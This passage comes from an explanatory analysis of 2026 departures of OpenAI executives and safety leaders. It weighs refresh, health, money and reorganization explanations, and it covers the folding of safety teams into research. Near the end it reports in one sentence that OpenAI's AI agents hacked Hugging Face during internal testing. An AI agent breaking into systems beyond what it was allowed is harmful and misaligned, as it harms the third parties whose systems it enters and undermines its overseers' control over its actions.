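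The second account fits the commercial executives fairly well. Lightcap had stepped down as chief operating officer four months before leaving, and OpenAI had Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, ready to succeed Dresser. But the unnamed insiders who call departed colleagues underperformers may be defending the people who wanted them gone. A planned refresh also can't explain the exits of Simo and Kate Rouch, the marketing chief. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that both had left their roles for health reasons. Two-thirds of the organization had reported to Simo, so her exit alone forced a large reshuffle, in which Brockman took over many of her duties.

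It is also hard to call the departures an "exodus" based on a list of names, because the list does not show how many executives stayed or how many would leave in an ordinary year. Money may have played a part too. OpenAI had recently let employees sell some of their shares, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million. People with that much money can leave even if they have no grievance and management isn't pushing them out.

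OpenAI's trouble keeping safety staff began well before its 2026 preparations for a listing. The company disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and, according to Gizmodo, its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. 金融界 relayed a Business Insider list of eight safety leaders who had left in recent years.

Heidecke had run safety systems since 2024. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) cited a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. An OpenAI spokesperson said that good safety decisions require understanding what models can do, and that good research decisions require understanding their effects on safety. Combining the teams could let safety staff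 influence a model earlier, but it could also weaken their objections, because the executive who hears them is also responsible for research progress.

The memo is good evidence that Heidecke left during a reorganization, but it does not show whether Heidecke objected to the new structure. A few weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during internal testing. That made the timing of the exit look worse, but it does not show that the two events were connected. There is even less evidence about why Bakalar left. Neither Forlini nor Axios gave a reason, so there is no basis for calling the departure a protest over safety or part of preparing for a listing.
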